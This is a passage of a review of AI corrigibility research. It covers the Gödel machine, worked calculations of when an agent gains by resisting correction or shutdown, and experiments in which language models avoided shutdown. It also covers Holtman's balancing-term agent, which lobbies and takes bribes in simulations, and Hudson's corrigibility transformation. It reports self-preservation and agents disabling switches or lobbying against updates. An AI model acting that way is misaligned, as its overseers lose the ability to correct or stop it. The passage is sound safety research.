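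Hibbard (2012) had earlier proved a weaker result in *Model-based Utility Functions*. Hibbard's agent also evaluates changes with its current utility function, but it switches only for a strict improvement, and the proof shows that it never switches. This result depends heavily on the rule about ties. An ignorant agent would also never switch under that rule, because it sees no gain in changing, but it would have no reason to avoid a ruinous change if ties could go either way. Everitt and colleagues let the realistic agent break ties in any way and show that none of its optimal policies leads to harm. Schmidhuber's ">" corresponds to Hibbard's rule, but Schmidhuber also describes a relaxed machine that uses "≥" and can adopt any rewrite that is provably no worse.

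These proofs assume that the agent always finds the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, consider one whose choices can fall short of the best by a small amount ε. In the worst case, the value it loses from step t onwards is about

min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1−γ)).

The first term grows because a loss far in the future counts for very little today, so an agent can accept a disastrous change as a negligible error. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the possible loss is 0.01 at first, about 1.5 by step 500, and 100, the total value available, by step 918.

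Other imperfections don't compound in this way. If the agent optimises perfectly but has a slightly wrong utility function or model of the world, self-modification adds nothing to the worst-case loss, though that loss can still be large. With errors of 0.01 and the same γ, the bound is 2 for a wrong utility function and 99.5 for a wrong model of the world. These are worst-case bounds, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that typical agents would do so badly.

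### The price of resisting

Everitt and colleagues add that a realistic agent will resist designers who try to correct its mistaken utility function. Their theorem doesn't prove this, because their model covers only changes the agent makes to itself, but a simple calculation shows when the claim would follow.

Suppose a system produces 10 units a day, measured by its current objective. After day 20, its developers will give it a new objective, and its behaviour will then produce only 2 units a day by the old measure. It can prevent the change at a single cost of 50 units. Over a lifetime of T days, accepting the change yields 200 + 2(T − 20), and resisting yields 10T − 50. Resisting pays if

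8(T − 20) > 50,

which means T > 26.25.

| Lifetime in days | Total if it accepts | Total if it resists | Better by the old objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 200 | 150 | Accept |
| 26 | 212 | 210 | Accept |
| 27 | 214 | 220 | Resist |
| 100 | 360 | 950 | Resist |
| 365 | 890 | 3,600 | Resist |

The system would give up at most 8(T − 20) units to prevent the change, which is 640 units for a life of 100 days and 2,760 for a year. Therefore, even if developers make resistance require a larger sacrifice, a longer-lived version of the same system may still resist. Shutdown is the special case in which output falls to zero, so the daily loss is 10 and resisting brings a net gain after 25 days.

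If resistance has a 50% chance of failing, the expected benefit halves and the break-even lifetime rises to 32.5 days. The system could instead spend the 50 units on influencing the change, for example by persuading the developers to choose a milder edit. An edit that leaves 6 units a day rather than 2 would be worth up to 4(T − 20) units.

*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) treats possible human override as an expected loss to the agent's goal, equal to the probability of an intervention times the loss it would cause. An agent might reduce this expected loss by complying, making itself indispensable, influencing the people in charge or removing them. Good behaviour is therefore weak evidence that an agent has no incentive to avoid override, since complying may be the easiest way to reduce the expected loss.

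The incentive disappears if the agent expects intervention to help. Clark points out that even an agent certain of its goal may value overseers who catch its mistakes. Suppose the developers' change has a probability q of fixing an unnoticed fault and raising output to 14 units a day by the old measure, and otherwise lowers it to 2. The expected output is 2 + 12q, so a planner that puts q above two thirds expects more than 10 units a day and would welcome the change.

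### Patience and longer lifetimes

Discounting reduces the incentive to resist by shrinking later losses. If the change is about to happen and the system will run forever, the discounted loss is 8/(1 − γ), which exceeds 50 only when γ is above 0.84. If the system has to give up the 50 on day 1 to prevent the change after day 20, γ has to be above about 0.947.

A low discount factor would make the system easier to correct, because a less patient system has less reason to protect its objective from its developers. But it would also make the system less careful about protecting that objective from its own errors. In the worst case that Tětek and colleagues describe, an agent with γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01 can lose everything by step 67, compared with step 918 for γ = 0.99.

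The length of a system's lifetime may depend on what the system does, and Schmidhuber notes that the utility formula accounts for this. He gives the example of a robot that needs a litre of petrol an hour and earns reward in proportion to how long it lasts. Maximising reward leads the robot to maximise its expected lifetime, without a separate instruction to survive. If each day yields 10 units of reward, the robot gains by giving up anything less than 10 units for an extra day. If the days ahead would bring negative reward overall, it would maximise reward by stopping early.

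Extending a system's lifetime can also make resistance worthwhile. Suppose the system in the table has 26 days to live, so its best choice is to accept the change, which gives 212. It then finds a way to live for 100 days, but using it reduces its total by 200. If it extends its life, it gets 360 − 200 = 160 by accepting the change and 950 − 200 = 750 by resisting. Extension and resistance are each worthwhile only in combination, so a test that offered them one at a time would show the system declining both.

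Schmidhuber mentions reward per time interval as an alternative utility function, which gives a different result from total reward. Suppose a system that earned 10 units a day for 100 days could give up 50 units to run for ten more days at the same rate. Its total would rise from 1,000 to 1,050, but its average would fall to about 9.5 a day. A system that maximises the average therefore loses this reason to run longer, but it still has a reason to resist a change that would lower the average.

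Trained agents have learned to extend their lifetimes in very simple settings. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a grid game by Carissa Cullen and colleagues that lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a button. Ordinary reinforcement learning agents often learn to press it, because the extra time lets them collect both coins on the board. Cullen and colleagues also trained agents to show no preference between game lengths, so those agents collect fewer coins whenever a longer game would have been better. Holtman and Hudson instead remove the incentive to resist by changing what the planner counts.

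### Do trained systems plan like this?

The argument applies only to a planner that can foresee the change and link it to later outcomes, and whose objective depends on those outcomes. Facebook's ranking formula had no model of its own future weights, so it gave the program no basis for opposing a change to them. The argument more plausibly applies to a language model working as an agent for weeks, but there are several reasons to doubt that it does.

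One objection is that rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* that an agent which drops a goal never fails to pursue a goal it has at the time. It pursues the old goal before the change, and afterwards it no longer has that goal. In an online discussion of the paper, a critic replies with the case of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button. The critic argues that she is irrational when she decides not to press it, because she still has the goal then and keeping it is a necessary means to finishing the wall.

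Another participant in the discussion distinguishes two sums that an agent might maximise. The realistic agent adds up the value of all future states by its current standard, while the hedonistic agent values each state by whatever standard it has when that state arrives, and so has a reason to adopt goals that are easy to satisfy. Southan and colleagues do not predict that AI systems will abandon their goals. They accept that a system may protect its goals for other reasons, and a planner built to maximise the realistic agent's sum has such a reason. Their objection works against the claim that every rational agent would preserve its goals, but it does not apply to the Gödel machine.

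Real agents may also care about several things. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, observes that money would help with many of a person's goals, but most people would not rob a bank to get it because they also value fairness and other people's welfare. A system that values honesty or obedience might likewise refuse to resist on moral grounds. How much this helps depends on how the system weighs such values. Suppose it counts disobedience as a single loss of 1,000 units. Resisting in the earlier example then loses it 1,050 units in total, but it still comes out ahead after about 151 days. A fixed penalty only postpones resistance, whereas an absolute rule, or a penalty that grows with the system's lifetime, could prevent it.

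Formal results on shutdown depend on similar assumptions. Elliott Thornley proved that an agent will try to prevent its shutdown button from being pressed if it expects to do better with the button unpressed. Clark notes that a more patient agent will give up more to prevent this. Thornley assumes, among other things, that the agent does not mind manipulating the button. Thorstad replies that an agent which respects human wishes would mind, at least after someone had asked it to stop, and that the request would also be evidence that carrying on was dangerous. Both points are fair, but the first assumes that training has already given the system the right values, and its values may be what developers are trying to correct.

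Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár tried to show that training would often fail to do this. They take a reward function that favours shutdown in a new situation and swap the reward for being shut down with the reward for a state the agent can keep returning to. An agent that discounts the future only slightly then prefers to stay on. When there are many such states, most of the reward functions that fit the training data equally well favour avoiding shutdown. Thorstad objects that this treats all those functions as equally likely to be learned, whereas modern systems carry over what they have learned to similar cases, so a model that has learned not to steal one kind of snake is unlikely to steal another. The coin-seeking agent shows that such generalisation can fail, but the theorem doesn't show how often.

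Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?* uses decision theory to examine what agents with randomly chosen desires would do. According to Clark, Gallow finds a bias towards preserving desires but none towards survival. This gives some support to the half of Omohundro's argument about objectives, although a bias across random desires is much weaker than a prediction about any one system.

The theorems also concern agents that maximise a utility function, while a trained system's learned goal may differ from the objective it was trained on. Alexander Turner, who led work on some of the best-known theorems about power-seeking, has argued that trained policies do not in general optimise their reward. A developer who trains a system on a lifetime sum therefore can't assume either that it will defend that sum or that it will defend no goal at all.

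Experiments have found resistance to shutdown in language models, but it does not look much like a Gödel machine's behaviour. Thorstad describes a study in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that the next request would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the prompt told them to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2% or less for the two OpenAI models but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% only when the prompt told it to put shutdown above everything else. In a separate test, researchers at Google DeepMind told three models how to comply, and the resistance disappeared.

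A planner defending a fixed objective would have no reason to give in just because someone had explained the procedure. These models seem to have been weighing one instruction against another, and their task was to finish the problems. The models date from 2025, and the experiment gave them no long future to protect, so it is weak evidence of how a system that expects to run for months would behave.

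## Holtman's agent: a fixed outer objective with a replaceable inner one

A Gödel machine would resist most new objectives because it would evaluate the change by its old one. Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, removes most of the incentive to resist by dividing the objective into two parts. The outer part, the container reward function, stays the same for the agent's whole life. It refers to an inner part, the payload reward function, which authorised people can replace at an input terminal. The agent maximises the container reward, but which actions earn it depends on the current payload.

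### The container reward

If the container simply passed on the payload's scores, the agent would have a reason to interfere with updates. It could gain by keeping a generous payload in place, or by persuading people to upload one that paid an infinite reward at every step. Holtman therefore adds a balancing term. The container reward for one step is

R = i(x, x′) if i = p,

R = i(x, x′) + V_p − V_i if i ≠ p.

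Here i is the current payload and p is the payload from one step earlier, so the two differ only in the step just after an update. The rest of the world is in state x before the step and x′ after it, and i(x, x′) is the score the current payload gives this change. V_p is the discounted total score the agent could expect from now on if it kept p forever, and V_i is the same total for i.

The balancing term is a single reward that makes up for whatever the agent loses through the update, or a single penalty that offsets whatever it gains. Holtman illustrates this with a three-step lifetime in which the old payload yields 20 a step and the new one yields 10. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the rewards are as follows.

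| Step | No update | Update after step 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 18 | 9 + (18 + 16.2) − (9 + 8.1) = 26.1 |
| 3 | 16.2 | 8.1 |
| Total | 54.2 | 54.2 |

If the new payload yielded 30 a step, the balancing term would be negative and the total would still be 54.2. The agent therefore gains nothing by preventing the update or bringing it forward.

The general proof works in the same way. Just after an update, no action can change the balancing term, so the agent chooses whatever is best under the new payload. Its position is then worth V_i from future rewards plus V_p − V_i from the balancing term. The total is V_p, which is what the same position would have been worth under the old payload. One step before the update, the agent therefore has no preference between a future with the update and one without it. Holtman repeats the argument backwards, one step at a time, to cover lifetimes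 of any length.

### Indifference and the 2015 requirements

The balancing term comes from Stuart Armstrong's 2010 proposal of "utility indifference". Under this principle, as described in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017), an agent that shuts down should receive whatever reward it would have expected if it had carried on. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) applies the same idea to a change of reward function.

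Their example is a robot that works at a concert, first at the door and then at the bar. At the door it gives wristbands to people it judges old enough to drink. A human checks 1% of these decisions, and the robot loses a point for each mistake found. At the bar it earns a point for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband. A robot that maximises the sum of both rewards gives everyone a wristband, because this earns it an average of 0.99 points per visitor, compared with about 0.50 for judging ages honestly.

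Armstrong and O'Rourke correct this by adjusting the robot's reward when it changes jobs. They add the door reward that the robot could still have expected and subtract the bar reward that it now expects. The robot therefore no longer gains by handing out extra wristbands at the door to make its bar job easier. It judges ages as well as it can, and later serves whoever has a wristband.

The 2015 paper *Corrigibility*, by Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Armstrong and Eliezer Yudkowsky, set out requirements for an agent with a shutdown button. Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, an earlier version of the design, lists them:

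1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to cause someone else to press it.
4. It builds helpers and successors only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal task.

The 2015 paper also included a correction term, but it was calculated from the moment before the button press. Part of the calculation assumed that the button would not be pressed, and the agent could exploit this assumption. Suppose the agent builds an arm that will press the button if the agent loses a coin-toss bet, and then places the bet. The agent wins in every future where the button stays unpressed, so the bet looks like a certain gain.

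Holtman simulated this with a factory that could bet one step's production, double or nothing. The agent with the 2015 correction took the bet even with a 30% chance of winning. Holtman's agent, whose balancing term looks only forward from the update, declined when the chance was below 50%. But it gave the arm no weight in that decision, so at better odds it would build the arm and bet, which breaks the third requirement unless the arm costs something to build. Because the agent is indifferent to the button, it has no motive to press it for its own sake, but also no reason to avoid pressing it as a side effect.

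### The car factory

Holtman tests the main design on an agent that runs a car factory for 25 steps. The original payload is

2 × (new petrol cars) + 1 × (new electric cars).

Just after the sixth step, people who have become more worried about global warming upload a new one:

−2 × (new petrol cars) + 1 × (new electric cars).

At each step the agent can build ten petrol cars or ten electric cars. It can also build nine petrol cars and spend the remaining resources on lobbying, which delays the upload by L steps. Holtman compares the agent with a baseline agent that has the same payloads but no balancing term.

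Lobbying means giving up one petrol car, worth 2. A step's delay lets the factory earn 20 from petrol cars instead of 10 from electric ones, a gain of 10. Ignoring discounting, the baseline agent should therefore benefit from lobbying if 10L > 2, or L > 0.2. With a discount factor of 0.9, which Holtman used in the earlier paper's simulations, the threshold rises to about 0.22 because the gain comes at least one step after the agent gives up the car.

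The first act of lobbying gains the agent more than this suggests. The upload happens only at the end of a step, so even a slight delay seems to postpone it by a whole step. In the earlier paper's simulations, the baseline agent lobbied once even when L was 0.1.

| Lobbying power L | Baseline agent | Agent with the balancing term |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Upload after step 6 | Upload after step 6 |
| 0.2 | Lobbies once and gains one step | No lobbying, upload after step 6 |
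| 0.4 and 0.6 | Lobbies in most steps until a much later upload | The same |
| 0.8 | Lobbies for almost its whole life, upload at the end | The same |
| 1 | Lobbies in almost every step from the sixth, upload at the end | The same |
| 2 | Lobbies in about every second step from the sixth, no upload | The same |
| 5 | Lobbies in about one step in five from the sixth, no upload | The same |

The most powerful baseline agents lobby less often than the weaker ones, because each attempt gains them more time. The frequency of lobbying therefore understates the danger of the agents that escape the update completely.

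The totals show why the balancing term works. They assume that L = 1 and ignore discounting.

| Agent | No lobbying | Lobbies once | Lobbies 19 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 310 | 318 | 462 |
| With the balancing term | 500 | 498 | 462 |

Without lobbying, the agent with the balancing term earns 120 in the first six steps and 190 from electric cars in the other 19. The balancing term adds 380 − 190 = 190, which brings the total to 500, the same as 25 steps of petrol cars. Each act of lobbying then reduces the total by 2, with no gain to offset it.

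Developers could instead try to balance the payloads by hand. In Holtman's earlier simulations, where the agent could lobby for a later or earlier change, it delayed the change when an electric car was worth 1.5 afterwards, hastened it at 2.5, and did neither at exactly 2. But developers would have to set these numbers before switching the agent on, because if they waited until the update, the agent could lobby them over the numbers too. The balancing term avoids this because the agent calculates it when the update arrives, whatever the new payload is.

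### Two proved properties and their conditions

Holtman proves two properties of the agent. First, it always takes the same action as an agent whose current payload will never change, provided that a working terminal correctly reports what the payload was one step earlier. Second, its choices do not depend on who or what controls future uploads. This second property also requires that the copy of the payload inside the agent's computer aff 

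ects the outside world only through the agent's actions.

The last condition matters because the agent could otherwise inflate its compensation. Holtman found that without a similar condition, the agent in the earlier design would build a device to sabotage its own electric car production. The device would switch on only if it detected the new reward function in the agent's computer without the container around it. This happens only in the imagined future that the agent uses to calculate V_i. If the device halved V_i in the factory example from 190 to 95, the compensation would rise from 190 to 285. The agent would then lobby for an earlier update to collect it. Holtman's remedies are to shield the computer so that no device can read the function, or to change the calculation so that the device has nothing to detect.

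The second property also allows some manipulation. In another of Holtman's simulations, if the factory keeps building petrol cars after the upload, people conclude that the terminal is broken and, after three steps, attack the factory to disable its petrol equipment. The agent's lobbying can delay this attack as well as the upload. The agent with the balancing term lobbied to delay the upload when L was between 0.4 and 0.8, but not when it was 0.3 or below, or 1 or above.

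The first property explains this: the agent plans as if it will always have the petrol payload, so it expects to ignore the upload and then suffer the attack. Delaying the upload delays the imagined attack. A more powerful agent stops lobbying against the upload because it expects to hold off the attackers for most or all of the factory's life. Holtman finds it encouraging that the safety layer works better for more powerful agents. This is weak reassurance, because it depends on the agent expecting to win a conflict with people, and the pattern might differ in another kind of conflict.

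Both proofs carry over to an agent that learns to predict its surroundings. Holtman builds the two conditions into the form of the agent's predictive model, so a version of each property holds from the moment someone switches the agent on, however little it has learned. A learning agent can still make dangerous mistakes for other reasons, such as failing to predict that a faster production process will cause an explosion. Armstrong and O'Rourke add that developers must calculate the compensation from the agent's own estimates, even if they are wrong, because compensation based on better estimates would not cancel the gain or loss the agent expected.

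The proofs apply only to a planner that reads its container reward and calculates V_p and V_i. They would not cover a language model whose learned goal differed from its training objective, even if developers included a balancing term in the training rewards.

### Planning as if the payload will never change

The drawback of the first property is that the agent deliberately ignores what it knows about future updates, which Holtman calls "bureaucratic blindness". In one simulation, the agent can stop production for a step to install equipment that raises petrol car output from 10 to 16 a step. When this option is available only at step 6, the agent takes it, but the update arrives immediately and it never uses the equipment. Before discounting, it gave up 20 for an expected gain of 12 × 19 = 228, and gained nothing. The baseline agent invests only if it can break even before the update.

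Holtman compares the agent to a government office that keeps awarding solar panel subsidies under the current rules until the day they change, even if its staff know that the subsidies have failed. This behavior is useful because a team that plans as if its goals are fixed won't spend money lobbying its managers to keep them. But such waste would probably grow if people updated the payload often, since each update can make recent investments useless.

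The agent may also neglect equipment that a later payload will need. In another simulation, the factory's electric car equipment breaks at step 10 unless the agent services it at step 3. The petrol payload is still in force at step 3, so the agent skips the service. After the upload, it builds electric cars for a few steps and then does nothing for the rest of its life. The baseline agent, which takes the coming update into account, services the equipment.

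Holtman restores the maintenance by adding a penalty to the petrol payload. The agent loses 10,000 if the factory reaches a state from which an agent with the electric payload could earn less than 5. People could add similar penalties for many other payloads, but they would have to think of suitable ones in advance, and keeping the factory ready for all of them would cost money. In the earlier paper, Holtman includes a version of this as a sixth requirement, that the agent must maintain the sensors and equipment it will need for shutdown.

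The second property makes the agent indifferent to the signals that reach its computer, but not to the physical device that sends them, so it might take the input terminal apart for spare parts. In the earlier paper's simulations, the agent left its button alone if disabling it reduced that step's output by 1%. If disabling it raised output by 1%, the agent either disabled it or pressed it, whichever option was available. Carey similarly warns that a naive form of utility indifference, which compensates the agent for shutting down, may still leave it with a reason to avoid the button.

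Engineers therefore have to make tampering difficult. Holtman suggests, for example, that the agent's computer should require regular signed messages giving permission to continue. People could then "press the button" by no longer sending them, and the agent would have to steal or break the encryption key to prevent this.

### Helpers, bribes and bad uploads

An agent that accepts updates may still build helpers that don't. Holtman simulates an agent that can add a second petrol assembly line, run by a helper that either obeys stop signals or ignores them. If both kinds of helper cost the same, the agent is indifferent between them. A penalty like the one for maintenance makes it choose the one it can stop, because an unstoppable petrol line would do badly under the later payload.

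The penalty would not cover a helper that made only petrol engines, because the payload counts finished cars. Holtman expects capable agents would usually prefer helpers they can redirect, since they can't be sure what they will need later. But an unstoppable helper can be an advantage against a competitor. Holtman says the mathematical problem of proving that helpers are safe is largely open.

The agent also has to keep its container reward intact. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that their agent would neither gain nor lose by deleting its correction, so it has no reason to keep it. Holtman's earlier agent does have a reason to protect its reward function, including the part that applies after an update. Its incentive to preserve its goal therefore helps keep it open to correction, but that incentive has limits. In one simulation, an outsider offers the agent extra petrol cars for removing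 the balancing term. The agent refuses four cars but accepts six, and then lobbies against the update.

Adding a penalty of 10,000 for changing the reward function increased the bribe required to about 5,000 cars. But a very large penalty might lead the agent to devote a lot of resources to protecting its computer from meteorites, or to give in to a threat that was barely credible.

Finally, the people at the terminal may choose badly. If they change their minds and upload the petrol payload again, the agent lets them and goes back to building petrol cars, even if this makes dangerous global warming more likely. Holtman intends this, because the design aims to leave people in control. The design also can't undo harm from the original payload, and people may not survive the discovery of a serious flaw.

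The design leaves open who should have access to the terminal. Holtman notes that behaviour the public wants to stop may be very profitable for the agent's owners. Emergency services might need the power to stop a fast and powerful agent without asking its owners first, though the owners could reasonably object. The balancing term makes the agent indifferent to how such disputes turn out, but it gives the agent no reason to help people reach a good decision. Armstrong and O'Rourke hope that later work will go beyond indifference, to agents that help people improve their rewards.

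## Hudson's transformation: objectives that accept their own replacement

Holtman's agent accepts a new objective because a balancing term makes up for whatever it loses by the change. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) instead proposes that developers let the agent refuse any update without penalty, then reward it as if it had refused even when it accepts. Rubi Hudson first published the idea in October 2025 and revised it in August 2026.

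Hudson gives three reasons for changing an agent's objective after deployment. Developers may have specified it badly, as OpenAI did when it trained GPT-4o on users' approval. They may have specified it well, but the agent learned a different one, as with the agent that went to the coin's old position. Or people may now want something different, perhaps because of information AI has given them. The agent's incentive to protect its current objective is the same in all three cases.

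### What counts as a corrigible goal

A goal in Hudson's sense is a reward function R together with a discount factor γ. Authorised people send updates through designated channels, such as a shutdown button or a code phrase. A goal is corrigible if the agent's best actions would be the same whether or not those updates took effect. In symbols, for every state s and every set of states C,

Best(s, P) = Best(s, P_C).

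Here P gives the probabilities of what follows each action, and Best(s, P) is the set of optimal actions in state s. P_C is the same as P, except that, in the states in C, an update from a designated channel leaves the old goal in place.

An agent has an off switch that someone is about to press. Finishing its task is worth 10 points, being shut down is worth 0, and unplugging the switch loses it 1 point. If the switch works, the agent's best action is to unplug it and finish the task, for a total of 9. If pressing the switch had no effect, the best action would be to leave it alone and get 10. Because the best action depends on whether the switch works, this goal is not corrigible.

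The definition covers only designated channels, so a corrigible agent may still defend itself against a thief who tries to reprogram it. But it may also resist its owners if they use a channel they forgot to designate.

### Building the transformation

Hudson's transformation first makes the agent maximise only its immediate score. If that score were the ordinary reward for one step, the agent would have little reason to resist shutdown, but it would also neglect any work whose rewards come later. Hudson therefore sets the immediate score equal to Q(s, a), the total discounted reward expected under the original goal after action a in state s, so the score already includes long-term consequences.

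This doesn't yet make the agent corrigible. Leaving the switch alone still scores 0 and unplugging it still scores 9, because the prediction takes the coming shutdown into account.

Next, developers let the agent refuse updates without penalty. Each action now has two parts: what the agent does, and whether it accepts any update that arrives meanwhile. *defining corrigible and useful goals*, Hudson's blog post on the proposal, compares this to replacing a "Shutdown" button with a "Please Shut Down" button. The agent no longer gains by unplugging the switch, since it can refuse an update and keep the full 10, but it would still refuse.

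The last two steps remove the reason to refuse. Developers score every action as if the agent had refused, whatever it actually chose, and add a small bonus δ for accepting:

R_C(s, a, refuse) = Q(s, a, refuse)

R_C(s, a, accept) = Q(s, a, refuse) + δ.

With a bonus of 0.1, the four possible actions in the example have these scores.

| Action | Original score | Transformed score |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
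| Leave the switch, accept shutdown | 0 | 10.1 |
| Unplug the switch, refuse shutdown | 9 | 9 |
| Unplug the switch, accept shutdown | 9 | 9.1 |

The best action is now to leave the switch alone and accept shutdown.

The agent gets the bonus whether or not anyone presses the switch, so it has no reason to cause a press. If it instead received a reward of 12 for shutting down, it would do best to press the switch itself. The bonus can also be large without distorting the agent's other choices, because it adds the same amount to every action that accepts. The agent also has no reason to run for longer to collect more bonuses, since Q counts only the original rewards.

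The transformed scores don't depend on p, the probability of a press. Under the original objective, if the agent can't refuse, leaving the switch alone is worth 10(1 − p), so unplugging is better whenever p exceeds 0.1.

### The theorem and its conditions

Hudson proves that the transformation produces a corrigible goal from any "basic" goal, meaning one that doesn't value its own survival for its own sake. The proof works because each action's score depends on what would happen if the agent refused. Making updates ineffective wouldn't change that, so the ranking of actions stays the same.

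The theorem also states that, until the first update request, the agent does as well by the original goal as an agent pursuing that goal directly. This requires that the world respond to the agent's actions and not to which goal it has, apart from differences in whether the goal persists. A supplier would break this condition by giving better terms to agents it knew would refuse shutdown, because two agents could then take identical actions and get different results.

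The revised paper adds that no other corrigible goal would serve the original goal better, and that the transformed agent also has an incentive to let people override it partway through an action.

The agent loses no performance before an update, but that does not mean it prepares well for one. Its scores are calculated as if it will keep pursuing its original goal, so it would share the "bureaucratic blindness" of Holtman's factory. Hudson relies on the original goal to make the agent keep people informed enough to request a shutdown and ensure that stopping does no harm. If developers got that goal wrong, the agent may do neither.

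### Foresight from predictions

*MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", describes a similar way to give a short-sighted agent long-term aims. The agent maximises its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how much each action improves its future prospects. An agent that spends ten steps setting up a trick gets no credit for the preparation unless the overseer thinks it useful, so training does little to reinforce tricks that the overseer can't follow.

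Hudson uses the agent's own predictions in place of the overseer's, because people's estimates would limit what the agent could achieve. This also gives up much of the protection that the overseer's estimates provide. If a hidden trick raises the reward, an accurate prediction will include that gain, and the agent will get credit for preparing the trick. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) warns of the same problem within MONA, where the method may come closer to ordinary reinforcement learning the more the approval depends on achieved outcomes. Hudson's transformation makes a faulty objective easier to replace, but it doesn't make the agent less likely to exploit the faults in the meantime.

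### Can an agent learn the predictions?

In practice, a neural network has to estimate Q. Hudson adds a second output for this to the agent's own network, so the predictions use the same information as the choice of action. Training compares each prediction with the rewards that follow. When no update arrives, accepting and refusing lead to the same outcome, so one experience can train both predictions.

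When an update arrives, the network can learn what follows a refusal only if the agent sometimes refuses. Developers must therefore let some genuine requests fail during training. *Defining Corrigible and Useful Goals* suggests making these refusals independent, so that repeating an important request makes it more likely that one will succeed. If the agent refuses 5% of requests, three in a row would all fail about once in 8,000 times. Hudson conjectures, without proof, that the refusal rate could fall to zero over time.

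Errors in the predictions don't affect the incentive to accept, because accepting and refusing use the same estimate, but they can affect the incentive to leave the switch alone. Suppose the agent believes a refusal would fail with probability f. Leaving the switch alone and accepting then scores 10(1 − f) + 0.1, while unplugging it and accepting still scores 9.1, so the agent unplugs the switch if f is above 0.1. Hudson's remedy is to predict what would happen if the refusal succeeded, but the agent still has to learn this from real refusals.

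Training can also reward a network for mispredicting. It can check only the prediction for the action the agent takes, so the network could appear more accurate by undervaluing risky actions and steering the agent towards predictable ones. Hudson proposes a zero-sum competition between two predictors, which would remove this incentive.

One commenter on the blog post objected that learning these values means running an agent that resists updates for many steps, which seems feasible only in simulation. Hudson replied that a pretrained model would need less of this training and that training any very capable system poses the same difficulty. The reply is fair, but developers using this design would deliberately build a working refusal mechanism, so if the system failed to learn the bonus, they could be worse off than before.

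The commenter also questioned the assumption that agents follow causal decision theory, choosing actions only for what they cause. An agent that believed its current choice also determined its choices in similar situations might care about more than one step's score. Hudson expects ordinary training to favour causal reasoning but knows of no robust way to ensure it, and lists this among the proposal's biggest theoretical limitations.

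### When blocking an update is free

The transformation discourages the agent from blocking an update only when blocking it lowers the agent's score. If unplugging the switch didn't affect the score, the agent would score 10.1 either way and might or might not unplug it. If unplugging it added 0.5, perhaps by freeing a socket, the agent would unplug it and score 10.6.

The goal would still be corrigible by the formal definition, because the agent would unplug the switch even if pressing it had no effect. The definition therefore rules out a motive for blocking updates but not the act itself. Holtman's agent had the same weakness. Hudson acknowledges the problem and recommends building the update channels so that disrupting them always leaves the agent at least slightly worse off. Engineers would have to ensure this for every method of disruption the agent could find, including ones they haven't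 thought of.

### New agents and altered goals

Holtman largely left open how to prove that the helpers an agent creates are safe. Hudson extends the refusal option to every agent the first agent creates, and every agent those create. Updating any of them requires the approval of all its active predecessors. The transformation then scores the first agent as if it had refused on behalf of them all, so the first agent gains nothing by making its helpers harder to correct.

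Corrigible helpers may still take more resources to build, so Hudson adds a penalty for creating a non-corrigible one, larger than the most the agent could gain by doing so. If a non-corrigible helper would bring a value of 15 and the best alternative 12, the penalty must exceed 3. The agent would then give up as much as 3 in value to build something that does the same job but falls outside the developers' definition of an agent. *Defining corrigible and useful goals* concedes that nobody has a comprehensive definition of what it means to create an agent.

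The transformation also removes the hedonistic agent's incentive to raise its later scores by altering its own goal. Hudson's agent gets its score after it chooses an action but before it carries the action out, so the score is already fixed by the time the agent could change its goal or beliefs.

This holds even if the agent has learned a somewhat wrong version of the transformed goal, as long as that version gives the right scores while the goal is unchanged. Its predictions could still be wrong if they count high scores under an altered goal as real success. Hudson suggests switching between several goals during training to discourage this. The proof also doesn't cover an agent that feeds false inputs to its reward model.

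### Two gridworld experiments

Hudson tested the transformation in two small grid worlds. In one, the agent earned a reward of 32 for reaching a target but had to cross two tiles, each with a 90% chance of triggering shutdown. One tile sent a proper shutdown request and the other an improper one, and the agent could disable either by pressing a button. The agent was meant to disable only the improper tile and accept a proper shutdown.

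Hudson trained each of five versions 64 times. These are the results when both tiles were active at the start:

| Version | Accepted proper shutdown | Refused it | Disabled the proper tile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 6.3% | 78.1% | 10.9% |
| Reward of 2 for shutdown | 6.3% | 78.1% | 10.9% |
| Reward of 128 for shutdown | 9.4% | 75.0% | 10.9% |
| No ability to refuse | 0% | 0% | 62.5% |
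| Transformation, with a bonus of 8 | 89.1% | 0% | 3.1% |

The tile sent a request 90% of the time, and the transformed agents accepted nearly every one. When both tiles were off, they always reached the target. As the theory predicts, most of the agents that could not refuse requests disabled the tile instead.

Few of the agents trained with the reward of 128 accepted shutdown, although it was worth four times as much as the target. All five versions had begun with 512 practice episodes in which they always refused, and the later training apparently didn't last long enough for these agents to discover the better option. The experiment is good evidence that agents can learn from the transformed reward, which favours acceptance at every step, but weaker evidence about the incentives that the other rewards create.

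In the other grid world, the agent earned a reward of 1 for each fruit, ripe or unripe. Picking an unripe fruit under supervision had a 90% chance of triggering an update to a policy that picked only ripe ones. Hudson trained each version 32 times and tested it in 1,024 random environments, at three densities of fruit. The table shows how often the agent accepted an update during a 32-step run.

| Version | 60% of tiles with fruit | 40% | 20% |
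|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 5.1% | 5.0% | 5.1% |
| Reward of 64 for updating | 96.4% | 88.0% | 74.4% |
| No ability to refuse | 30.0% | 47.9% | 64.5% |
| Transformation, with a bonus of 2 | 97.7% | 98.2% | 95.0% |

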